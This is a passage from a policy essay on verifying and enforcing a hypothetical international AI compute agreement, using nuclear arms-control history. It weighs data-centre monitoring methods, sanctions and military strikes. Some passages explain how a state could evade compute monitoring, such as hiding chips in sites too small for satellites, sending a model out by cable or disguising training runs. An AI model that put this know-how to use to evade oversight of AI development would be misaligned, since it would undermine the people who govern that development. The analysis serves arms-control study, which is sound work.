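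Restricted access is a weaker warning of a seizure when honest hosts also restrict access because they fear attack. Suppose that 5 per cent of hosts are preparing a seizure and that all of them restrict access. If only 2 per cent of honest hosts do the same, there is a 72 per cent chance that a host restricting access is preparing a seizure. If half of honest hosts do so, the chance is under 10 per cent. An inspection agency therefore gives better warning of a gradual takeover if hosts trust it not to pass on military secrets and if its members do not threaten the installations it inspects.

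### Monitoring a data centre

AI could make the trade-off worse. An article in War on the Rocks notes that some nuclear agreements rested partly on both sides accepting parity and mutual vulnerability, and that a race for a lasting monopoly in AI may offer no similar reason for restraint. Inspectors in a data centre might also see valuable algorithms or learn which military agencies use the machines. Scher and colleagues list the leak of sensitive information among the drawbacks of their own draft agreement.

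*Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) suggests judging any monitoring technology by how much it lets states observe without the host's help, how far states can demonstrate control over the information it collects, and how it affects concealment. The main methods for monitoring data centres differ a good deal in how far states can demonstrate that control.

| Method | What inspectors learn before a seizure | What other states can still use afterwards |
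|---|---|---|
| Chip counts and cameras | How many chips the site holds | An upper limit on how fast the host can train |
| Portal monitoring | Which equipment enters and leaves | Confidence that the last count was right |
| Resident inspectors | What the chips and staff are doing | The time of the takeover and a description of it |
| Power measurement | How hard the chips are working | Very little, once the host controls the meters |

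Counting chips is the simplest method. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could start immediately by visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to check that none leave. Inspectors learn little from a count about what the chips compute, so a host should find it one of the easier measures to accept. The count also gives other governments the main figure they need to estimate breakout time.

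Portal monitoring means that inspectors check everything that passes through a site's gate but don't enter the building. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, up to 30 American inspectors lived outside a missile factory at Votkinsk in the Soviet Union, and Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. For thirteen years, the Americans checked that the missiles leaving Votkinsk were permitted SS-25s and not the similar, banned SS-20s.

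A data centre suits this method in one respect, because 100,000 H100s fill about 12,500 servers and nobody could carry them out unnoticed. But someone could send a trained model out by cable. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, and a line carrying 100 gigabits a second could transmit it in 80 seconds. If the inspectors limited outgoing traffic to one megabit a second, the transfer would take about three months. Scher and Thiergart favour a related limit on the links between groups of chips. A group of 128 might have fast internal connections but an external one that is only fast enough to send text to customers, and too slow to train a large model jointly with other groups. After a seizure the host could install faster cables or carry the model out on a disk.

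MIRI's draft would give inspectors continuing physical access to the chips, at least until engineers have developed reliable monitoring devices. Resident inspectors would probably be the first to notice if the company's engineers stopped coming to work or officials took over the control room. But resident inspection is the most intrusive of these methods, and the host can detain the inspectors or send them home.

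Scher and Thiergart think it would be difficult to distinguish training from answering customers' questions by power use alone, though temporary access to the code would help inspectors learn what each kind of work looks like. Both can keep chips busy, and a government that wants to cheat can schedule its work to disguise the difference.

Inspectors could instead try to account for all the computing a site does. The operator would record each job, and the inspectors would rerun a sample, to show that too few hours remained for a forbidden training run. At 40 per cent utilisation, a run of 10^24 operations takes about 700,000 H100-hours. A data centre with 100,000 H100s has 72 million chip-hours in a thirty-day month, so inspectors would have to account for more than 99 per cent of them to rule out one such run. Rerunning the jobs also requires a data centre that both governments trust with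 their secrets, and none exists.

### Chips that inspectors cannot find

All these methods work only at sites the inspectors know about. In July 2026, Koopmanschap and Barten divided verification into three sub-problems: keeping monitored facilities within the rules, bringing all new chips into such facilities, and finding existing chips that nobody has declared. They conclude that as the amount of computing needed for a violation falls, finding undeclared chips becomes impossible before the other two do.

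New chips are fairly easy to track because so few companies can make them, and in the worst case governments could halt production. Inspectors check each chip in a monitored facility individually, so a lower limit on training makes inspection more expensive but still possible. Smaller hidden sites, however, are harder to distinguish from other buildings.

A data centre with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts. Satellites can usually spot it because it needs large cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of only 2,000 square metres. A data centre with 1,000 uses chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container with no distinctive equipment outside. In one test, software that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that size. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their detection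 threshold of 10,000 chips rests on this single analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better, but they also think a government trying to hide a site might succeed with 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

At 40 per cent utilisation, 1,000 H100s would reach the limit in MIRI's draft in about a month, and 100 would reach it in less than ten months. Someone could therefore break the agreement at a site too small for satellites to recognise. Public records identify the companies that own 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of the rest, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for. These are probably scattered among many owners, but a year-long run of 10^26 operations would need less than 1 per cent of them.

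The taxonomy does not address national sovereignty, how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement, or how to respond to a detected violation. Its last resort at known sites is to cut the power while inspectors keep verifying that the chips stay off. The omissions matter here because, after a seizure, the host controls the power and the inspectors have left.

After a seizure, the host could also hide chips that inspectors had been monitoring. It could move 100,000 chips from a known data centre into ordinary buildings, with 1,000 in each. Moving them would interrupt the host's work, and slow connections between the buildings would make training less efficient, so a host in a hurry would probably use the chips where they were. But a host that expected an air strike would have good reason to spread them out. Other governments would know from the inspectors' last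 count how many chips to look for, but they would not know where to look.

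## Deciding that a state has broken the rules, and imposing sanctions

Even if inspectors report a seizure the day it happens, other governments still have to agree that the host broke the rules and then punish it. Fred Iklé, a RAND Corporation strategist who later ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, addressed this problem in a January 1961 *Foreign Affairs* article, "After Detection—What?" American officials were then trying to negotiate a nuclear test ban, and argued mostly about how to catch violators. Iklé pointed out that a government may expect to be caught and still violate an agreement if it thinks it can "discourage, circumvent, or absorb" the reaction.

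*Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (Roberts, 2001) reports that Iklé thought sanctions would affect cautious governments more than adventurous ones. He also thought the injured states would find sanctions hard to keep up, because they usually have other business with the violator that matters more to them. He expected little from world opinion, since people soon forget.

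Iklé also thought it was not enough for the injured states to restore the military position they would have had without the agreement. If that is the worst a violator can expect, it loses nothing by trying, which Iklé summed up as "heads you lose, tails we're even". To deter it, the other states have to leave it worse off than before, which means paying for larger armed forces and risking a faster arms race. *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, Iklé's 1960 RAND study, had made the same distinction. The distinction matters even more for a seizure than for secret cheating, because a host that seizes a plant openly has already accepted that everyone will know.

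### The quarrel over the veto in 1946

The consultants behind the Acheson-Lilienthal plan did not include punishment for violations. According to Wu, James Conant, the president of Harvard and a member of Acheson's committee, had told them that sanctions were a matter for the UN Security Council. Privately, they expected a violation to lead to war. Baruch's team complained that a plan without sanctions was only a warning device. Lilienthal accepted the description, but he and Acheson replied that absolute security was unattainable.

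Baruch persuaded President Truman to add penalties and to exempt them from the Security Council veto. In his speech to the UN Atomic Energy Commission, he listed the seizure of one of the Authority's plants among five offences that should bring swift punishment. He also suggested trying the individuals responsible, as the Allies were then doing at Nuremberg. He thought a government that seized a plant might have a bomb within twelve months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret, which left too little time for a long argument in the Council.

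Acheson, Lilienthal and their advisers unanimously opposed the penalties. Acheson wrote in his memoirs that Moscow could see them only as an attempt to turn the United Nations into an alliance supporting an American threat of war. The influential American columnist Walter Lippmann argued that punishing a great power meant fighting it, regardless of the voting rule. Commerce Secretary Henry Wallace told Truman in a July 1946 letter that the veto was irrelevant, because once a country broke the treaty, the others would be free to do whatever they thought necessary, including declaring war. Time's *The Inflexibles* added that a nation immoral enough to commit a major violation would probably also refuse to accept its punishment.

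These critics were right about war, because a government strong enough to fight the violator can do so without the Council's permission, and a vote won't persuade one that is afraid to fight. Their argument is weaker for sanctions, because one country can bomb a reactor alone, but cutting off the host's trade requires most of its trading partners. A Security Council resolution legally obliges every UN member to take part. If a permanent member vetoes the resolution to protect an ally, its companies can take over the business that others give up. The veto therefore matters most when the host is a small or middling country with a permanent member as an ally.

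The Soviet Union, which was usually outvoted at the UN, would not give up the veto. Gromyko said in July 1946 that abandoning the unanimity of the great powers would be wrong and perhaps fatal. The Americans had felt the same way a year earlier. Wu quotes an account of the UN Charter negotiations in which American experts looked for a way to override a single veto, then gave up because their own government would not let others order its forces into action. Baruch's delegation answered that states would be waiving the veto by choice and for atomic energy alone. It also suggested bypassing the Council by defining "armed attack" in the treaty to include early preparations for atomic war, so that other states could respond in self-defence without a vote.

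Delegates privately called the veto clause "unrealistic", according to Time's *Faces to the Sun*. When Baruch consulted the American military chiefs, Eisenhower and Admiral Nimitz doubted that sanctions would work or that other governments would accept them. In 1947 the Soviet Union offered to let the control agency take some decisions by majority vote "in appropriate cases". Wu thinks the Americans missed an opportunity by not finding out which cases the Soviets meant. *Disarmament and Atomic Control* (Freeman and Yaker, 1958) reports that American delegates had quietly stopped demanding a waiver of the veto by 1952.

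### From an inspector's report to a UN resolution

Article XII of the IAEA's Statute sets out the current procedure. Inspectors report non-compliance to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board of Governors, a committee of 35 member states. If the Board agrees, it calls on the state to correct the violation at once and reports the violation to the agency's members, the Security Council and the General Assembly. If the state does nothing within a reasonable time, the Board can cut off the agency's assistance and demand the return of material and equipment supplied through the agency. The agency can also suspend the state's rights as a member. It cannot stop others from trading with the state, so serious sanctions have to come from the Security Council or governments acting on their own.

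The Board can find a state in non-compliance by a simple majority, with no veto. To impose sanctions, the Council needs nine votes out of fifteen and no veto from a permanent member. The standard safeguards agreement lets the Board report a state to the Council when the agency cannot verify that the state has diverted nothing, so a host cannot protect itself just by throwing the inspectors out and leaving them without evidence.

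| Case | Evidence emerges | Board reports the case to the Council | First UN nuclear sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea, false declarations | 1992 | April 1993 | None over this finding |
| Iran, undeclared enrichment work | August 2002 | February 2006 | December 2006 |
| North Korea, expulsion of inspectors | December 2002 | February 2003 | October 2006 |
| Syria, undeclared reactor | September 2007 | June 2011 | None |

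Most of the delay in Iran's case was at the Board. By November 2003 inspectors had documented years of undeclared work, but Britain, France and Germany wanted to negotiate first, and the Board did not formally find Iran in non-compliance until September 2005. It then waited more than four months before reporting Iran to the Council.

North Korea's expulsion of the inspectors is closer to a seizure. The IAEA Board reported it to the UN Security Council within seven weeks, which is quick for a body of 35 governments. Because China preferred talks and did not want its neighbour to collapse, the Council imposed no sanctions for more than three and a half years, until five days after North Korea's first nuclear test.

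Roberts explains such delays without reference to the veto. A violation that endangers a country's neighbours may pose no danger to most other members of the treaty. In the 1990s Middle Eastern governments did little about North Korea, and East Asian governments did little about Iraq. Roberts also reports that allies had come to distrust American accusations, partly because the Reagan administration failed to convince them that the Soviet Union and its allies were using toxin weapons in Asia. A seizure largely avoids this problem of distrust, because the inspectors can testify that soldiers removed them from the site, and they work for an agency to which nearly every government belongs. But a distant government that believes them may still see no reason to give up its trade with the host state.

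### Rules that apply without a new vote

Pierre Goldschmidt, a Belgian engineer who ran the IAEA's safeguards department from 1999 to 2005, proposed that the UN Security Council decide how to respond to a violation before it knows which country will break the rules. It would adopt a binding standing resolution under Chapter VII of the UN Charter. If the IAEA later found any state in non-compliance, that state would automatically have to give inspectors wider access and suspend enrichment and reprocessing. If it refused, other countries would have to end military co-operation with it. A state that left the NPT after such a finding would have to keep its existing nuclear material and equipment under safeguards.

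A permanent member may accept a general rule more readily than a resolution against its ally. Once the Council had adopted the rule, that member could not veto its use, because applying it would not require a vote. The Council has never adopted such a rule, perhaps because each permanent member can guess which of its allies would be affected first. The proposal also leaves the Board to decide whether a violation has occurred, so penalties against Iran would have started in September 2005, fifteen months before the actual sanctions but three years after the first evidence. In a case like North Korea's expulsion of inspectors, penalties would have started over three years earlier than they did.

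Suppliers can also write penalties into their contracts. American law requires nuclear trade agreements to let the United States demand its material and equipment back if a buyer without nuclear weapons explodes a nuclear device or breaks its safeguards agreement. In Resolution 1887 of 2009, the Security Council encouraged all suppliers to ask for a similar right that also covers buyers who leave their safeguards agreement.

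The clause gives the supplier only a right to ask for its equipment back. India made the plutonium for its 1974 test in CIRUS, a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Canada ended its nuclear co-operation with India, but the reactor kept running until 2010. Nobody can dismantle and return a working reactor without the host's help, since much of it is dangerously radioactive. Chips are easier to ship, but a host that has just seized 100,000 of them to train a forbidden model will not send them back. The clause does remove the host's claim to be the rightful owner, which makes a supplier's embargo easier to defend.

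Snapback is the only one of these designs that governments have used. Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran limited its enrichment and the Security Council lifted its sanctions on Iran through Resolution 2231. Any government in the deal could notify the Council that Iran was seriously failing to keep its promises. The old sanctions would then return unless the Council passed a resolution within thirty days to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that resolution, so Russia and China had agreed in advance to a procedure in which their vetoes could not protect Iran.

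### The return of UN sanctions on Iran, 2025

The United States was the first to try snapback, in August 2020, two years after it had left the deal. The procedure was clear, but the rule had not settled who could start it. The United States argued that it still could because Resolution 2231 listed it as a participant. Thirteen of the other fourteen Council members disagreed or declined to support it, and most governments acted as though the sanctions had not returned.

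Britain, France and Germany had a stronger claim, because they had stayed in the deal. They started the snapback process on 28 August 2025, seven weeks before the provision was due to expire. By then Iran had far exceeded the deal's limits on enrichment, and inspectors had lost access to the bombed sites. On 19 September the Council voted on whether to keep the sanctions lifted. Russia, China, Pakistan and Algeria voted in favour, nine members voted against and two abstained. A week later Russia and China proposed a six-month delay, which also got only four votes. The sanctions returned on the night of 27 September.

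Iran, Russia and China rejected the result. They argued that the Europeans had broken the deal themselves by failing to deliver its economic benefits, and had skipped its procedure for settling disputes. In October the three governments told the UN that Resolution 2231 had expired on schedule, so in their view no UN sanctions remained. Under snapback, Russia and China could not veto the return of sanctions, but they could still refuse to enforce them.

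The sanctions also added less pressure than their history suggests. They again banned arms sales to Iran, prohibited it from enriching uranium and froze the assets of listed people and companies, but they did not ban its oil exports. The United States had penalised foreign buyers of that oil since 2018, and China was already buying nearly all of it. The rial fell to record lows in the autumn of 2025, when Iranians were also afraid of another war. The European Union restored its own sanctions, which did cover oil and banking, but it had little trade left with Iran.

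Iran became less co-operative in the months that followed. Earlier in September it had agreed with the IAEA in Cairo on how to resume inspections, but after snapback its ministers declared the arrangement void. Inspectors had still not returned to the bombed enrichment sites when the second war began, five months after the sanctions came back. Five months is too short to tell what sanctions alone would have achieved, and the fighting makes the later evidence hard to interpret.

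Snapback restores old sanctions, and a new AI agreement would have none to restore, so the Council would have to adopt penalties at the start and suspend them while members complied. A host with 100,000 H100s could also complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about the thirty days that snapback takes.

### Who could declare a violation of an AI agreement

MIRI's draft agreement would create an Executive Council, its own version of the IAEA Board. Any member could complain about another, and the accused government would have five days to explain itself. The complaint would then go to the Council, which could order more monitoring, require the government to give up hardware or call for sanctions. The Council could also approve a short-notice "challenge inspection" of a suspected site, which the host would have to open within 24 hours.

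Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, challenge inspections also require consensus in the Executive Council, so the United States or China can block an inspection of its own data centres or an ally's. Baruch wanted to prevent the Security Council's five permanent members from vetoing their own punishment, but this draft gives a veto to the two states with the most installations to seize.

Scher and colleagues reduce the damage in two ways. The technical staff must pass everything they learn to the American and Chinese governments, which also run their own verification programmes. If China blocked an inspection, American officials would still have their satellite pictures and the monitoring records, and China would have to explain its refusal. The draft also lets a member impose trade restrictions, freeze assets or go to the UN Security Council without the Executive Council's approval,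 and use force as a last resort. In effect, Scher and colleagues accept Wallace's argument that the other parties will do what they think necessary. But smaller members would have to decide whether to join an American or Chinese embargo without an agreed finding of a violation.

The draft's challenge inspection is modelled on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but it reverses the Convention's voting rule. Under the Convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of a 41-member council vote within twelve hours to stop it. For a body with only two members, the nearest equivalent would be to let an inspection proceed unless both objected. Each government could then force an inspection on the other, and the draft's limit of twenty inspections a year in any one country would restrain harassment. Washington and Beijing might refuse to sign on those terms, since the targets could include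 military data centres. An automatic rule may also go unused. No member has ever requested a challenge inspection under the Convention, although several have accused others of cheating.

The draft's deadlines are short by diplomatic standards. If a complaint took the full five days and the Executive Council approved an inspection immediately, inspectors would enter on the sixth day. By then, a data centre with 100,000 H100s could have performed about 2 × 10^25 operations, twenty times the draft's limit.

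### Leaving before breaking the rules

A government can avoid the question of whether it broke a treaty by withdrawing first. Finke examined eight arms-control and environmental agreements and found that none specified conditions under which the whole treaty would end. They deal mainly with members that want to leave early. The usual withdrawal clause in arms-control treaties, like the NPT's, requires a notice period and lets the departing member decide for itself whether "extraordinary events" justify leaving.

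A notice period is useful if the other members can act during it. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the size and number of warships, a member had to give two years' notice. Japan gave it in December 1934. Britain used the time to design new battleships and began building two of them on 1 January 1937, the day after the treaty lapsed. Since a battleship took about four years to build, two years' warning was enough to keep Japan from getting far ahead.

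North Korea's case shows that a shorter notice period may be of little use. In March 1993 it gave the three months' notice that the NPT requires, then suspended its withdrawal one day before it was due to take effect. In January 2003 it announced that it was resuming the old notice and would leave the treaty the next day. The Security Council never ruled on whether this was lawful.

Finke proposes that an AI agreement run for five years, while a new organisation works out when it would be safe to relax the limits. Members could leave earlier on four months' notice. He chose four months because that was the fastest anyone had built a frontier data centre. If a country outside the agreement started building one, members could leave in time to stay ahead of it. This notice period is fairly short by the standards of a survey of 86 international agreements. It protects members from outsiders better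 than from each other, because a departing member could spend the four months collecting data and testing code within the limits, start its large run as soon as the notice period ended, and finish 10^26 operations a month later. Finke would leave the clause out if no outsider could realistically catch up.

Scher and colleagues would make leaving the agreement much harder. A member must give twelve months' notice and, before it leaves, either hand its large clusters and chipmaking equipment to other states or make them permanently unusable. A government that left to train a forbidden model would then have nothing to train it on. It would presumably refuse to give up the chips, but that would break the agreement and give other states a clear breach to act on, which they lacked when North Korea withdrew. However, fewer governments would join on these terms, because none could be sure of getting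 its AI industry back if the agreement turned out badly. Scher and colleagues also acknowledge that sanctions did not stop North Korea after its withdrawal.

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons has another kind of barrier to withdrawal. A member involved in an armed conflict remains bound until the conflict ends, so it cannot leave when it would most want to. According to Finke, ninety-five states have accepted this rule, but none of them has nuclear weapons.

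### When the threat should be enough

Suppose that a host values a seizure at G, that other states impose lasting sanctions with probability p, and that those sanctions would cost the host C. If the host keeps what it has seized while under sanctions, the threat deters it only if

p × C > G

A host state with an annual output of $500 billion would lose $20 billion a year, or $100 billion over five years, if sanctions reduced its output by 4 per cent. If it sees a 40 per cent chance of such sanctions, its expected loss is $40 billion. A government that values the seizure at $60 billion will go ahead. To stop it, other states would have to raise the probability above 60 per cent or the total loss above $150 billion.

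The table gives the expected loss for different probabilities and durations, at the same $20 billion a year.

| Chance of sanctions | Lasting 2 years | Lasting 5 years | Lasting 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $8 billion | $20 billion | $40 billion |
| 40% | $16 billion | $40 billion | $80 billion |
| 80% | $32 billion | $80 billion | $160 billion |

Only three of the nine combinations exceed $60 billion. Sanctions that are almost certain but last only two years deter less than sanctions that are half as likely but last five, which is why Iklé's worry about short memories is important. Automatic rules such as snapback mainly raise the chance that sanctions start. They do less to make sanctions last, because governments that dislike the sanctions can stop enforcing them without formally repealing them.

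Sanctions also have to be harsher than a response that takes the plant back. If the chance of a response is 40 per cent, sanctions must do the host harm equal to at least 2.5 times its gain. If the response also took away the gain, an additional penalty of 1.5 times the gain would be enough, because the host would keep the gain only in the 60 per cent of cases where nobody acted.

No government knows these quantities for another country, and a ruler does not bear the same loss as his country. If a dictator minds only a quarter of the national loss, even the most severe combination in the table amounts to a $40 billion loss for him. Sanctions already in place further weaken the threat of new ones. By 2025 Iran had been under severe American sanctions for seven years, so UN sanctions could add only the losses that the American ones had not already caused.

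### What sanctions have achieved

The best-known general dataset comes from Hufbauer, Schott, Elliott and Oegg, whose *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (third edition, 2007) covers 174 cases since the First World War. They judged sanctions at least partly successful in 34 per cent of them. The rate was about half when the sanctioning country wanted a modest change of policy, which would not include giving up a bomb programme, and about 30 per cent when it wanted to weaken the target's military power.

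These figures may be too high. In *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (1997), the political scientist Robert Pape re-examined an earlier edition, which counted 40 successes in 115 cases, and accepted only five of the 40. He argued that in many of the others, military force had decided the outcome or the target had never conceded what the sanctioning state demanded. Much of the disagreement is about how much credit sanctions deserve when governments also used other pressure.

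Counting only imposed sanctions can also make the policy look less effective than it is. If a threat works, the target gives way and no sanctions are imposed, so the count consists mostly of targets that resisted. Nicholas Miller tested this for nuclear weapons in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), using worldwide data from 1950 to 2000 and his own list of American sanctions against nuclear programmes. In the late 1970s Congress made the threat credible by passing laws that cut off aid to countries acquiring enrichment or reprocessing technology outside the rules. Miller found that after this, countries that depended heavily on the United States became less likely to start weapons programmes. Sanctions imposed on programmes already under way mostly failed, because the governments still willing to pursue weapons had little to lose from American displeasure.

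In one of his main cases, South Korea arranged in the mid-1970s to buy a reprocessing plant from France. American officials warned that the purchase would endanger loans for a nuclear power station and the alliance itself. South Korea cancelled the purchase in January 1976. The case also shows a weakness in the general finding, since countries that depend on the United States often have its military protection and therefore less need for a bomb. Statistics can only partly separate the effect of fear of losing trade from the effect of confidence in an ally.

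North Korea fits both parts of Miller's pattern. In June 1994 the United States was seeking UN sanctions when North Korea agreed to freeze its plutonium programme. Roberts reports that Robert Gallucci, the chief American negotiator, gave sanctions an important part of the credit, though the Americans were also considering an attack and offering two reactors. After 2006 the Security Council imposed sanctions and tightened them repeatedly. By 2017 they covered coal, iron, textiles and seafood, and limited oil imports. North Korea's recorded exports fell from about $2.8 billion in 2016 to about $240 million in 2018. South Korea's central bank estimated that the North's economy shrank by 3.5 per cent in 2017 and 4.1 per cent in 2018.

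North Korea kept its weapons and went on producing material for more. Enforcement then weakened, although the resolutions stayed in force. In March 2024, Russia, which was buying North Korean ammunition for its war in Ukraine, vetoed the renewal of the UN expert panel that investigated violations.

Imposed sanctions had more success with Iran before 2015. American and European measures in 2012 roughly halved its oil exports. In the 2015 deal, Iran accepted limits on its programme in return for the lifting of sanctions. It removed about two-thirds of its installed centrifuges and got rid of nearly all its enriched uranium, but it kept enriching, although the Council had demanded since 2006 that it stop. In 2018 the United States restored its own sanctions, even though the IAEA was still reporting that Iran kept to the limits. Any government that now considers giving up its programme for sanctions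 relief has to allow for the chance that the relief will not last.

### Why sanctions lose force after a seizure

Before a seizure, a host can avoid the entire cost of sanctions by doing nothing. Afterwards, it can avoid only the remaining cost, and it has to give up something it already holds to do so. For example, a host that values a plant at $60 billion would not seize it if it knew that sanctions were certain to cost it $100 billion, spread evenly over five years. But if it miscalculated and has now held out for two years, only $60 billion of that cost remains. If it also thinks there is only an even chance that other states would keep the sanctions lifted, giving up the plant is worth $30 billion to it, half of what the plant is worth, so it will keep the plant and endure the remaining three years of sanctions.

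Sanctions also work slowly. If they cost the host in this example $20 billion a year, it loses less than $2 billion in the first month, and a month may be all it needs to make its first weapon or train its model. A leader who has publicly defied the world may also find it humiliating to back down, even if economists advise it.

Fuel suppliers keep some leverage after a seizure, mostly over the host's electricity. Russia supplies the fuel for Iran's power reactor at Bushehr and takes back the spent fuel. If Iran broke openly with the IAEA, Russia could stop supplying fuel until the reactor ran out, but Iran's enrichment plants use Iranian uranium and would keep running. The threat of a cutoff might still persuade a country that gets half its electricity from foreign fuel, and it would be strongest if all the suppliers had promised beforehand not to replace fuel that another supplier withheld.

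Chip suppliers have more to withhold, because their customers want a new generation every year or two. Suppose a host has a five-year contract for 500,000 chips a year, the rate reported for the Emirates. If it seizes the first year's delivery, it gains 500,000 chips and gives up two million newer ones, whereas if it waits until the fourth delivery, it gains two million and gives up 500,000. The supplier's leverage therefore shrinks with every shipment, though less quickly than it would if old chips kept their value. An exporter keeps more leverage by spreading out its deliveries. The threat of losing future deliveries would be a much stronger deterrent to a government that wants an AI industry than to one that wants a single forbidden system.

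Almost none of this would restrain the United States or China. In April 2025 the two governments raised tariffs on each other's goods above 100 per cent, which stopped much of their trade. By mid-May they had suspended most of the increases because both economies were suffering. Sanctions on either country over a seized data centre would have to last for years. The governments imposing them would be giving up one of their largest markets, and the state they were punishing might already have what it wanted from the seizure.

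## Military action by other states

Sanctions take months or years to hurt the host state, which keeps the plant in the meantime. Governments that cannot wait that long can accept the seizure, retake the plant, destroy it, or threaten force and hope the host gives way.

| Choice | What it requires | What the host may still have afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the seizure | Confidence that the host will not use what it makes | Everything |
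| Retake the site | Troops who can get in and stay | Whatever it moved out first |
| Destroy the site | Aircraft, missiles or saboteurs, and the right location | Material, files and staff that were elsewhere or survived |
| Threaten force | A host that believes the threat | Everything, if it calls the bluff |

If a raiding party found a few hundred kilograms of enriched uranium at a seized site, it could fly the material out. It would have to destroy 100,000 H100 chips on site, because the 12,500 servers that hold them weigh about 1,600 tonnes.

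### When a government gains by attacking first

A pre-emptive attack tries to forestall a blow that is about to fall. In a preventive war, a government fights now because it expects its rival to be stronger later. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, give the condition under which this is rational: the expected shift in power must outweigh the cost of the war. If L is what a state would lose by facing an armed rival, and c is what a war would cost it, the state has a reason to attack when

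L > c

In their model the rival knows this when it decides whether to arm. If others can see the decision perfectly, peace prevails, because arming would bring on a war before the rival had gained anything. War becomes possible when the rival can arm unseen and present the others with a finished weapon. A state that puts the probability of this at q has a reason to attack when

q × L > c

With L = 100 and c = 20, the state attacks if it sees a more than 20 per cent chance that its rival is arming, so it may attack a rival that is probably innocent. In a simplified version of the model, the attacker has no evidence at all. The rival then arms only some of the time, because the attacker would always strike a rival that always armed, and would never strike one that never armed, which would make arming safe. In equilibrium the rival arms with probability c/L, which leaves the attacker indifferent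 between striking and holding back, and four strikes in five hit a government that was not arming. If better weapons cut the cost of war to 5, nineteen strikes in twenty do. Debs and Monteiro also conclude that more effective preventive wars are more likely to hit innocent targets, and illustrate their theory with the American invasion of Iraq in 2003.

An open seizure comes close to the case of perfect visibility. This gives the consultants of 1946 a better argument than the one they made, because a host has no reason to attempt a seizure if it knows that other states will see it and attack. But those states must be able to attack before the host has its weapon, and they must stand to lose more by letting the host get it (L) than by attacking (c). If the host can do enough damage in return, the threat of attack is not credible, even when the breach is obvious.

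Uncertainty can also keep governments from attacking. *Peaceful Uncertainty* models states that must estimate future shifts in power from past and present capabilities, and finds that standard models predict too many wars because they assume states know those shifts in advance. This fits AI better than nuclear material, because other governments know roughly what a host can do with enough stolen plutonium for a bomb but can only guess what it would gain from a month with 100,000 chips.

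Both formulas assume that the war ends the danger. If a strike only delays it, the attacker has to compare its losses from the strike with the value of the delay. Suppose a state loses 10 a year when it faces an armed host and 20 when it carries out a strike. The strike is worthwhile only if it sets the host back by more than two years.

### Osirak and the record since 1942

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-supplied research reactor near Baghdad that was under IAEA safeguards. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* reports that the raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. Prime Minister Menachem Begin said that Saddam Hussein would otherwise have built three, four or five bombs.

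Using new Iraqi sources, Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) found that the raid triggered a secret weapons programme that had not existed before, but also pushed Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route. A decade later, despite gross inefficiency, Iraq was on the threshold of a weapons capability. American investigators who searched Iraq after 2003 came to a similar view of the route, writing that losing the reactor drove Iraq to "a more clandestine uranium enrichment program" by the mid-1980s (quoted in Arms Control Wonk, *Osirak Revisited*, 2005).

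Nobody knows when Iraq would have built a bomb if the reactor had survived. Braut-Hegghammer thinks the reactor was meant to teach Iraqi scientists the skills needed for a larger one outside safeguards, which would make the raid less urgent but not pointless. France also refused to help Iraq's nuclear programme after the raid.

The main drawback she identifies, provoking a government into a decision it had not yet taken, hardly applies after a seizure, because the host has already decided. In *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, a Belfer Center policy brief of October 2011, she suggests that the outcome depends on how advanced the target is, which still matters after a seizure. A state with little nuclear industry may give up after an attack because rebuilding costs too much, while one that can already make its own bomb material can rebuild quickly and has a new reason to do so. A small country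 that seized a foreign-built plant it could not copy would be closer to Syria, whose programme depended on one main installation, a reactor. Israel bombed it in September 2007, before it had started up. Syria bulldozed the ruins and is not known to have built another.

*Attacking the Atom* (Kreps and Fuhrmann, 2011) examines 16 attacks on nuclear installations between 1942 and 2007. It finds that peacetime strikes modestly delayed the target's programme, and that wartime strikes did less because they often missed or because the attacker did not know where to aim. It counts only two peacetime strikes, Osirak and the Syrian reactor, so the peacetime finding rests on two raids by one air force against countries with one main site each. In the 1991 war, American bombers faced a larger programme in Iraq. They damaged many plants but missed others because nobody in Washington knew they existed.

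The political scientists Fuhrmann and Kreps also studied which programmes attract attacks. *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* covers every known case from 1941 to 2000 in which a state struck another's nuclear installations or seriously considered it. They found that fear of retaliation or condemnation did not deter governments that felt sufficiently threatened. Fuhrmann's own survey of cases suggests that such concerns sometimes did matter. India called off a strike on Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta in the 1980s partly because it expected foreign condemnation, and the United States left Chinese and North Korean plants alone partly because of the military consequences. The statistics count strikes that were only considered together with those carried out, so they may miss the effect of these concerns where it is greatest, in the decision to go ahead.

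Every strike that Fuhrmann lists on a state without nuclear weapons hit an undemocratic government, and most attackers had already fought the state they struck. He calls an American attack on British nuclear plants in the early 1950s unthinkable, and notes that Zambia could have done little about a South African bomb. The threat of force therefore restrains a host that has a strong enemy. A well-liked democracy, or a country whose neighbours are all weak, could seize a plant with much less risk of attack.

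In *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (January 2012), Fuhrmann and Kreps thought an attack on Iran less likely than the press suggested, because Israel and Iran had never fought each other directly. Israel did attack in June 2025, but by then the two countries had exchanged missile and air strikes twice in 2024, which fits the pattern behind the forecast, that states tend to attack the nuclear facilities of countries they have already fought. Fuhrmann and Kreps also doubted that an attack would work, since Iran's programme was spread over many sites and Iran had the engineers to rebuild it.

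### Iran: the buildings and the uranium

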